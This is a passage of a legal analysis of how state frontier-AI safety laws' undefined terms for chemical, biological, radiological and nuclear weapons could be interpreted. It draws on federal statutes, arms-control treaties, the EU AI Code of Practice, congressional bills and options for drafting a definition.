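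Section 282 doesn't define "weapon of mass destruction", and the two articles disagree about which definition applies. Del Terzo and Dunne suggest using the one in section 2332a, which has no minimum number of victims, because section 282 refers to that crime. Mirasola uses the definition in the act that created section 282, which requires a weapon or device intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people". Mirasola's choice seems better, since Congress wrote that definition for the same act. The problem with the AI laws is closely similar. Lawyers can reach different definitions of an undefined term even when a federal statute points to related laws, so they will find it harder to agree about a state AI law that points to none.

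Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, told Jacobson that calling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction was plausible given the number of deaths and the fact that many victims don't know they have taken it. The political scientist Brendan Green said the label was "not even close to reasonable" given the history of the term. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* warns that treating potent drugs as weapons of mass destruction could dilute controls on real ones. It also criticizes the order's vague description of precursors, which gives one chemical family as an example and leaves businesses unsure what else it covers.

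The Brookings analysis assumes that the order allows prosecutors to bring terrorism charges over these weapons against drug cartel members. Del Terzo and Dunne argue more convincingly that only the statutes can do that. The cases described in STL.News' *Fentanyl WMD Order Changes U.S. Fight With China* (2026) fit their view, because the charges were for drug trafficking, money laundering or supporting a terrorist organization. However, a few cases can't show what prosecutors did everywhere.

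The order has no direct effect on the state AI laws. A president can't define a term in a state statute, and the order uses "weapons of mass destruction" while the AI laws use "chemical weapon". California also enacted its law three months before the order, and New York and Illinois later copied California's wording. A lawyer could still cite the order as evidence of how people use the words, but it would be poor evidence. The order describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", which doesn't quite call it a chemical weapon. It also warns that attackers could weaponize fentanyl, which suggests that it isn't a weapon yet.

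Ordinary drug dealing would in any case not meet the AI laws' single-incident requirement. According to Jacobson, synthetic opioids killed about 42,000 Americans in the year to April 2025, but these deaths came from separate overdoses.

Fentanyl can also kill many people at once. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas related to it into a Moscow theater where Chechen militants were holding hostages, and more than 100 people died. In 2021, the CWC's member states decided that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system doesn't count as law enforcement under the treaty, even though ending a siege looks like law enforcement. If a terrorist used a model's expert help to release such a gas in a theater, the gas would be a chemical weapon both under the treaty and in ordinary English, as it would have been before the order.

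The order could matter more under the July version of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Department, which takes instructions from the President, would administer the law. Officials might cite the designation to argue that help with making illicit fentanyl is help with a chemical weapon. Courts would still decide what the statute means, and a developer could make the same objections that Mirasola makes about section 229.

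## Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from nuclear reactions. A radiological weapon harms people or contaminates places with radioactivity, without a nuclear explosion. The weapons clause lists both without defining them, as it does with chemical and biological weapons, but other laws treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently from chemical and biological ones. The main legal definitions of a nuclear weapon require a device or some other finished weapon, so an owner's plans alone don't turn enriched uranium into a nuclear weapon, though they can make a drum of an ordinary chemical a chemical weapon.

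### "Atomic weapon" in the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. § 2014) defines an "atomic weapon" as "any device utilizing atomic energy" whose principal purpose is use as, or development of, a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. A test device therefore counts even if it could not be used in battle.

The definition excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device, if that part is separable. A separable missile is therefore not part of the atomic weapon it carries. The biological and chemical weapons treaties, by contrast, ban delivery equipment as well as the agents. In everyday English, the whole nuclear missile is a nuclear weapon, so a model that gave expert help with the missile might have helped create a nuclear weapon in the ordinary meaning but not under the act.

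The act classifies plutonium and enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need, as "special nuclear material". It classifies reactors as "utilization facilities", a category that covers certain equipment "except an atomic weapon". Neither bomb material nor a reactor is an atomic weapon under these definitions.

Section 2122, also in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, except as section 2121 allows for the government's own weapons work. In 2004 Congress added the words "participate in the development of", which cover early work better than "manufacture" does. A 2023 amendment on blocking nuclear couriers' vehicles lists atomic weapons, special nuclear material and atomic weapon components as separate kinds of cargo. The separate listing suggests that Congress did not consider the material or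 a component to be a weapon in itself.

The definition of an atomic weapon seems unlikely to include a bomb that scatters radioactive material, since Congress later wrote a separate crime for such devices. A literal reading might include one, because "atomic energy" covers energy from "nuclear transformation", and radioactive decay transforms one kind of nucleus into another.

### Material and weapons programs in criminal law

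Section 831 of the federal criminal code punishes people who steal nuclear material, smuggle it, or possess it without authority in circumstances likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) defines the offense without relying on the word "weapon". "Nuclear material" covers plutonium, enriched uranium, uranium 233, and natural uranium that is no longer in ore. Congress extended the section to byproducts of reactors and accelerators in 1996, after finding that federal criminal law did not adequately protect against "nonweapons grade, yet hazardous radioactive material".

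Section 832 punishes people who help a nuclear weapons program run by a designated terrorist organization or a state sponsor of terrorism. A "program" includes a plan to develop, acquire or produce a nuclear weapon, so someone who helps with enrichment can be guilty before any weapon exists. The AI laws have no similar term for the early stages, so they cover early help only if it is "assistance in the creation" of a weapon.

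Section 832 also defines "nuclear weapon", the term used in the AI laws, as "any weapon that contains or uses nuclear material". A court would still need the ordinary meaning of "weapon" to apply this definition, which doesn't require a nuclear explosion. A dirty bomb, an ordinary bomb packed with radioactive material, would be a nuclear weapon if it contained plutonium but not if it contained cesium from a hospital. The difference wouldn't matter under the AI laws, which also cover radiological weapons.

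The definition takes the meaning of "nuclear material" from section 831(f)(1), but Congress moved that section's definitions to subsection (g) in 2015. The 2022 edition of the U.S. Code still has the outdated reference. A similar error ended the *Gibbs* ricin prosecution, but a court could correct this one more easily because subsection (f) now deals with military assistance to prosecutors and contains no competing definition of nuclear material.

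Section 832(c) sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing or possessing a "radiological weapon" but doesn't define the term. The three states' AI laws don't define it either. A court interpreting section 832(c) would probably look for the meaning in section 2332h, which Congress enacted in the same 2004 act.

### Devices that release radiation

Section 2332h of the U.S. Code, *Radiological dispersal devices*, covers any weapon "designed or intended" to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life. It also covers "any device or other object" that is both capable of endangering life by releasing radiation and designed or intended to do so. The minimum sentence is 25 years.

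The phrase "other object" makes the section similar to the purpose test for chemicals. A man who plans to hide an unaltered radioactive source under a train seat is guilty even though he hasn't built anything, because the source is an object that can endanger life and he intends it to do so. But the section lists such objects separately from weapons, which suggests that Congress doubted whether "weapon" would cover them all.

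Congress added section 2332i, *Acts of nuclear terrorism*, to the U.S. Code in 2015, along the lines of a 2005 United Nations convention on nuclear terrorism. The section refers to radioactive material, devices and nuclear facilities without using the word "weapon". Possessing the material is a crime if the holder intends to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment.

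A person who keeps cesium for an attack commits nuclear terrorism under section 2332i, but that section doesn't define the cesium as a weapon. Chlorine kept for the same attack would be a chemical weapon under section 229F, because the definition of the weapon includes the person's purpose. In section 2332i, purpose is part of the crime instead, so a court that borrowed only the definitions would leave it out in the cesium case.

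### What the treaties define

The main nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, doesn't define "nuclear weapon". A definition is less necessary because the treaty restricts "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and the second phrase covers a nuclear explosive that a government says is for digging canals. The treaty also requires inspections to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses.

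The Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 agreement that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics suited to "warlike purposes". The test depends on the device's features, so a government couldn't avoid it by promising to use a bomb peacefully. Like the Atomic Energy Act's definition, the treaty's excludes a missile that is separable from the device.

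The Treaty of Rarotonga, which covers the South Pacific, goes further by defining "nuclear explosive device" to include a device for any purpose, even if it is unassembled or only partly assembled. A set of finished bomb parts would therefore count, while the Atomic Energy Act leaves that question open. Enriched uranium alone would not count under the treaty.

No treaty in force defines radiological weapons or bans them as a class. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a ban in 1979, but the negotiations in Geneva failed, partly because Sweden and some other countries also wanted to prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities. The 2005 nuclear terrorism convention requires governments to punish individuals, but doesn't prohibit governments from having radiological weapons.

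It is hard to read the whole weapons clause in its arms control sense, because a court could take only three of the four definitions from treaties. Radiological weapons would be left without one, and the definition of nuclear weapons would have to come from a regional treaty. The list of four is itself well established, since a United Nations commission grouped "radio active material weapons" with atomic, chemical and biological ones as early as 1948. Using the ordinary meaning of each term would at least let a court apply the same method to all four.

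### Three situations under the weapons clause

The table assumes that a model gives expert-level help and that the possible harm is large enough for the AI laws to apply. The last column shows the result if a court applied a purpose test like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention to radioactive material. No nuclear law defines a weapon this way, but the comparison shows what the device requirement leaves out.

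| Situation | Weapon in the ordinary meaning? | "Atomic weapon" under the Atomic Energy Act? | Covered by section 2332h? | Weapon under a chemical-style purpose test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers enrich uranium for a bomb but have no device | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Attackers build a bomb that scatters radioactive material | Yes, radiological | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
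| Attackers sabotage a reactor to expose a city to radiation | Arguable | No | Doubtful | Probably |

### Help with material but not with a device

Suppose a model gives a terrorist group expert help with enriching uranium but no help with building a bomb. The enriched uranium isn't a weapon in ordinary English or under any of the nuclear definitions. The weapons clause can cover the model's help only as "assistance in the creation of" a weapon, because the group needs the uranium to build one.

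Those words should be enough, although a developer might argue that its model helped to create a material and that the group alone created the bomb. A nuclear explosion is impossible without the material, and experts generally regard getting it as the hardest step for a terrorist group. The material is at least as closely connected to the bomb as an industrial precursor is to a poison gas. The same reasoning covers expert help with stealing the material, if the thieves want it for a bomb.

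The device requirement matters more if people are hurt before the group has built a bomb. If radiation from the group's workshop seriously injures sixty neighbors at that stage, the developer could argue that it has no weapons incident to report, as it could after the fire in the chemical attacker's garage.

On the other hand, the device requirement protects legitimate industry without an exemption. A company that enriches uranium for power stations has no nuclear weapon, no matter how much uranium it keeps, so applying the definition does not require examining its motives or stock levels.

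A developer may also ask whether the model's help falls under the exclusion for publicly accessible information. Much of the detailed knowledge is secret because "Restricted Data" under the Atomic Energy Act includes all data on designing weapons or producing special nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. But the exclusion depends on whether people can get the information elsewhere, so leaked details may qualify even if they are still legally secret.

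### A device that spreads radioactive material

A dirty bomb is the clearest example of a radiological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* describes radiological dispersal devices as "one type of CBRN weapon" and notes that attackers can also spread radioactive material without explosives. The report is good evidence of ordinary meaning because it uses the same four adjectives as the AI laws and was written for members of Congress, most of whom are not weapons specialists.

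The radioactive source hidden on the train is harder to classify, because it exposes passengers to radiation without spreading radioactive material. Many people would probably call it a radiological weapon if it injured everyone in a carriage, since somebody put it there to hurt them. Section 2332h covers it as an "object" whether or not it counts as a weapon.

Intent separates a radiological attack from an accident. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and people passed around the glowing powder they found inside. Four people died and about 250 had contamination on or in their bodies. The machine would not be considered a weapon, because no one intended to hurt anyone.

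A dirty bomb might make a business district unusable without injuring many people, so the $1 billion property threshold could matter more than the casualty threshold. A device designed only to contaminate buildings, at levels too low to endanger life, would fall outside section 2332h. Section 2332i would cover it, and so would the ordinary meaning of "radiological weapon", since people would still see its use as a radiation attack.

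The amount of damage could still be disputed. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of a "nuclear incident" lists "loss of use of property" separately from loss of or damage to property, but the AI laws don't mention loss of use. If an intact office tower has to stay empty for a year, its owner loses money, but an AI developer could argue that much of the loss isn't property damage.

### Sabotage of a reactor

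Two federal offenses treat sabotage as an attack on a nuclear facility, and neither requires a weapon. Section 2284 of title 42, *Sabotage of nuclear facilities or fuel*, punishes anyone who knowingly damages a licensed reactor or its fuel, or interrupts its normal operation by tampering with its controls. Section 2332i of title 18 covers anyone who, intending to kill or cause serious damage, damages or interferes with a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material or makes a release more likely.

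The Atomic Energy Act excludes atomic weapons from its definition of a utilization facility, so a reactor can't be an atomic weapon under the Act. A prosecutor might argue that a sabotaged reactor is an "object" that the attacker intended to endanger life under section 2332h, but this reading seems strained because Congress has written two other crimes for the situation. California's penal code is more promising because its definition of radiological agents includes an act designed to release radioactive material as a weapon without an explosion.

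In ordinary English, people would say that the attacker had sabotaged a reactor, not that he had a nuclear weapon. Some might add that he had used the plant as a radiological weapon, just as they might say that someone who opened a chlorine tank to kill the neighbors had used a chemical weapon. The argument is weaker for the reactor, because chemical weapons law takes the attacker's purpose into account, which supports calling the chlorine a weapon, and the nuclear definitions give no such support.

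The classification matters most when a person directs a model to break into the reactor's control system, because the weapons clause may then be the only part of the definition that applies, as with a hacked chemical plant. A careful developer would include such attacks in its risk assessment rather than rely on a doubtful argument that they involve no weapon.

If the attacker only wanted to shut the reactor down and cause a blackout, there would be no weapon on any reading, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion. There would also be no weapon if a model gave plant engineers bad advice and the reactor melted down. The Atomic Energy Act covers that kind of accident under the term "nuclear incident", which includes injuries and property damage from nuclear material whether or not anyone meant harm. The AI laws have no equivalent term, so the meltdown falls outside the weapons clause, as the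 leak from the pesticide plant does.

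## Laws and proposals that use other wording

The weapons clause does not cover a reactor meltdown or a pesticide leak because neither involves a weapon. Other lawmakers have described the same dangers with words such as "accidents", "risks", "hazards" and "weaponization". European rules use wording that covers accidents, and some proposals in Congress are also broader than the state laws. But none of these texts defines a CBRN weapon in its main definitions, so a court could not borrow a definition from them.

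### Attacks, accidents and materials in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the act's articles, lists "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" among the dangers that deserve attention. It mentions weapons only as an example of what AI can make easier to develop, acquire or use. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties.

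The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has more detailed wording. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", including help with "related weapons or materials".

The Code names accidents, so it covers the escape of a university's enhanced flu virus without anyone having to decide whether the virus was a weapon. A deadly leak from a pesticide plant is also a chemical accident in everyday English. The word "materials" helps the Code cover things that aren't weapons yet, such as enriched uranium, a purified toxin or a drum of precursor.

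The drawback is that nearly every chemical is a material and most chemical accidents are small. The Code excludes minor cases by requiring the risk to be systemic, a much less definite threshold than 50 deaths. "Enabling" is also an odd word for bad advice that causes a leak, and the Code's explanation of the CBRN risk is mostly about "malicious actors". A company could therefore sign the Code and still focus most of its testing on attackers.

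### The stages in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined powerful "dual-use" models to include those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These verbs are clearer than "creation or release", but they may not cover much more. If a model helps thieves steal a finished nerve agent shell, they have acquired a chemical weapon, though the model didn't help to create it. Under the state laws, the theft would matter only if it led to mass harm. That normally means somebody released the agent, and help with the theft could then count as help with the release.

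The order was narrower in one way, because that part of its definition covered only help to non-experts. The state laws apply to expert-level help regardless of who receives it, so they also cover a model that solves a problem for a skilled chemist.

The order also set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold could cover specialized design tools, which the state laws leave out.

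### "Risks", "threats" and "hazards" in Congress

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Its findings mention biological, chemical, cyber, radiological and nuclear "weapons", but the provisions that would have regulated developers refer to "risks".

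The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to design a test that every developer had to run before deploying a covered model. The test would have measured whether the model's outputs increased CBRN or cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defined that baseline as a person's ability to create such a "threat" without the model. The office could have prohibited deployment if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce risks to national security.

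"Risk" and "threat" are at least as vague as "weapon", but that would have mattered less in S. 5616. The office would have given developers a test and a standard way of scoring it, so they wouldn't have had to guess what a chemical risk was. The wording would still have limited the office, which could not have required the test to cover any other kind of risk.

A pesticide leak is a chemical risk in ordinary English, though rarely a risk to national security. An escaped pandemic virus would more easily count as both a biological risk and a risk to national security.

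The bill covered general-purpose models and models designed for outputs in biology, chemistry or nuclear development, but only if they exceeded 10^26 operations. It therefore would not have covered the small drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022.

In the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the definition of catastrophic risk refers to help with the "development or release" of a CBRN weapon. A later section would require a federal standards center to examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop CBRN "threats or hazards". Courts usually presume that different words in one statute mean different things, so a judge would have some reason to read "weapon" more narrowly than "hazard".

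The June draft also lacks the single-incident condition. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, "as a result of" the model's help. Deaths from separate murders using ricin sold by one business could therefore add up to the threshold over time, as could deaths from illegal fentanyl if it counted as a chemical weapon. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act restored the single-incident condition.

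Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 bill is called *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. It also refers to CBRN "threats or hazards", and it tells officials who test AI to consider systems trained mainly on biological sequence data that could contribute to "the creation of a pandemic or biological weapon". Without a comma, that phrase is ambiguous. "Pandemic" could stand alone, which would cover an outbreak that nobody intended, or it could describe the weapon, so that the outbreak would have to come from one. The first reading seems more natural, since hardly anyone speaks of a "pandemic weapon".

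### "Weaponization" in S. 2938

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The program would estimate how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes "a risk of weaponization" by adversaries of the US government, including hostile foreign powers and designated terrorist groups.

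S. 2938 doesn't define "weaponization" or specify what the adversary weaponizes. The term most naturally refers to weaponizing the AI system itself, because another section lists "weaponization potential" among the behaviors of tested systems. In California's penal code, weaponization means preparing a substance for use as a weapon, so that definition wouldn't help a court interpret the term in S. 2938.

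On the natural reading, an adversary who uses a model to plan a chlorine attack has arguably weaponized the model, whether or not chlorine is a chemical weapon. But the attacker would have to be an adversary, and Martin Kimber, the pharmacist who left mercury around a hospital, probably wouldn't count as one, because his grudge was against the hospital and not the government.

S. 2938 cites title 18, the federal criminal code, only to define "interstate or foreign commerce". It doesn't borrow a definition of weapons from title 18, even though that title also contains the weapons crimes. Blackburn's bill repeats the weaponization wording.

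The table compares the wordings on three events in which a model gives expert help and the harm is large enough to count.

| Wording | Lone American attacker releases chlorine in a crowd | Enhanced virus escapes from a university laboratory | Pesticide plant leaks toxic gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws: "creation or release" of a weapon | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
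| EU Code: "attacks or accidents" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110: "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons | Covered if the attacker is a non-expert | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| S. 5616: CBRN "risks" | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| S. 2938: "weaponization" by an adversary | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |

### Who could supply a meaning later

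California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These terms determine which models and companies the law covers. The department has no instruction to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", and its recommendations don't change the law until the legislature acts on them.

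California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an agency to update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation every year.

New York is more likely than California to produce an official definition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the RAISE Act. California's agency has no comparably broad power. From 2028, the New York department must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders with any updates it recommends, so it could propose a definition there if it thought it lacked the authority to adopt one by rule.

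Illinois will have a similar report, but not until 2029. According to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the report will go to the General Assembly and the governor and recommend updates to the act. The recommendations are apparently not limited to particular definitions.

Illinois may collect useful evidence before then. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must explain why it qualifies, so a company that reported a gas release because it counted the gas as a chemical weapon would have to explain why it did so. These explanations could become the first written record of how developers understand the clause, although companies that read "weapon" narrowly would often have nothing to report.

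The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would give rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and the bill's list of rulemaking powers doesn't include redefining catastrophic risk.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Requiring all developers to test whether their models help with industrial chemicals would largely settle what they must do about those chemicals in practice, without defining "weapon". The bill also provides for licensed private organizations to assess the largest developers. License applicants would have to submit the benchmarks they planned to use, so the Under Secretary could influence what counts as adequate chemical or biological testing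 by approving or rejecting those benchmarks.

### Citing the federal definitions

Lawyers and legislators have five main ways to handle the term, and the commentary on the state laws gives little help in choosing among them. DWT advises companies to assess whether their models could enable the creation of CBRN weapons but doesn't discuss what counts as one. MoFo repeats the clause without interpreting it, and the California committee analysis doesn't mention the wording.

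A legislature could define these weapons by citing federal criminal law. Developers in every state would then have the same definitions, along with court decisions applying them, such as *Fries* and *Kimber* on chemical weapons and *Levenderis* on possession of a toxin. The federal definition of a chemical weapon also has a workable exception for peaceful purposes, which a state could adopt by citing the whole section.

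Citing federal definitions works best for chemical weapons, because section 229F defines that term. For biological weapons, a drafter would have to adapt section 175, which refers to an agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". The federal definition of a nuclear weapon begins with "any weapon", and the statute that makes it a crime to possess a radiological weapon does not define the term. A drafter who cited federal law for all four types of weapon would still have to rely on the ordinary meaning of some words.

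The legislature would also have to choose between citing the federal text as it stands and citing it as Congress later amends it. Citing the current text would leave out later improvements, but including future amendments would let Congress change the state law, perhaps by accident, as the renumbering in the *Gibbs* ricin case suggests.

### A purpose test or a list

A legislature could instead write its own definition based on purpose. For example, it could count any toxic chemical, biological agent, toxin or radioactive material as a weapon if somebody makes, obtains or releases it to cause death, serious injury or serious damage. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "weapon" and would cover poisons not yet invented. It also would not need a separate exemption for vaccine laboratories and chlorine suppliers.

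The main weakness of this definition, as with the treaty definition, is that a developer may have to report an incident before anyone knows its cause. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring a report whenever the facts reasonably suggest an attack. Accidents would still fall outside the definition unless the legislature expressly added them, as the EU Code does.

A list of named agents would give much clearer notice. The California Legislature has told the Department of Technology, when it reviews the other definitions, to favor ones that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Of the five options, a list would best meet those criteria. An Illinois auditor could quickly check whether a company had tested its model on every listed agent.

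But official lists lag behind new weapons, and a developer can design its safeguards to cover only the listed agents. Adding common chemicals such as chlorine would make the list cover much of ordinary chemistry. An open-ended list avoids some of these problems but brings back the uncertainty that the drafter wanted to remove.

Listing capabilities instead of substances may work better, because developers already test capabilities. The 2026 federal policy on pathogen research takes this approach with its seven outcomes. A list for AI would also need to include help with obtaining and spreading natural pathogens, which that policy's outcomes leave out.

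### Agency guidance

Guidance can set different rules for testing and reporting, which is hard to do with a single definition. An agency could tell developers to test broadly but require incident reports only when there are signs of an attack. It could also revise its examples after a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature. S. 5616 is the most developed version of this approach because its office would have written the test itself.

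Much depends on the agency's expertise. New York's Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, but it has no obvious expertise in pathogens or nerve agents. The U.S. Senate bill addressed this by requiring its office to have experts in biotechnology and physics, though not in chemistry, and to consult the Energy Department and others. Detailed public guidance could also show attackers which kinds of help officials consider most dangerous. Testing under S. 2938 would be classified, which avoids that danger but tells the public less about what a developer has tested.

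An agency can only interpret the word the legislature chose. It could reasonably decide that chlorine released to kill a crowd is a chemical weapon. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that a leaking pesticide tank is one, and a court could reject that rule. State agencies might also adopt different readings, and political leaders could press for one that suits them, as the fentanyl order suggests.

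### Leaving the term open

The best argument for leaving "weapon" undefined is that its ordinary meaning already gives a clear answer for most of the attacks the laws address. An undefined term also covers attacks with new toxins and viruses without an amendment. It gives developers no list to draft around, so a company that wants to be safe has to think about what an attacker could do with its model.

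An open term also suits laws that mainly require planning and disclosure. Each large developer must publish a framework and follow it, so it can adopt its own precise definition and update it as the science changes. Vagueness is less unfair to such a company than to a criminal defendant like Carol Anne Bond. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation can be less precise than criminal law, partly because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask an agency to clarify it.

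The objection is that an open term gives some companies clearer notice than others. A company with weapons lawyers and former arms inspectors will understand the arguments for a broad reading, while a newer company may assume that "chemical weapon" means nerve gas. Two equally careful developers could run different tests, and the one with the narrower reading would save money and publish a shorter list of risks. Asking an agency is also more useful in New York, which can make rules, than in California. An employee deciding whether to report a danger, or an auditor checking a framework, has even less guidance when the company doesn't explain in the framework how it reads the clause.

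Legislators could answer much of this objection without defining "CBRN weapon" themselves. They could require each framework to state what the developer counts as one and whether the developer's tests cover accidents. Companies could still disagree, but regulators and the public could see where. Developers with the narrowest readings would then have to defend them before an incident.
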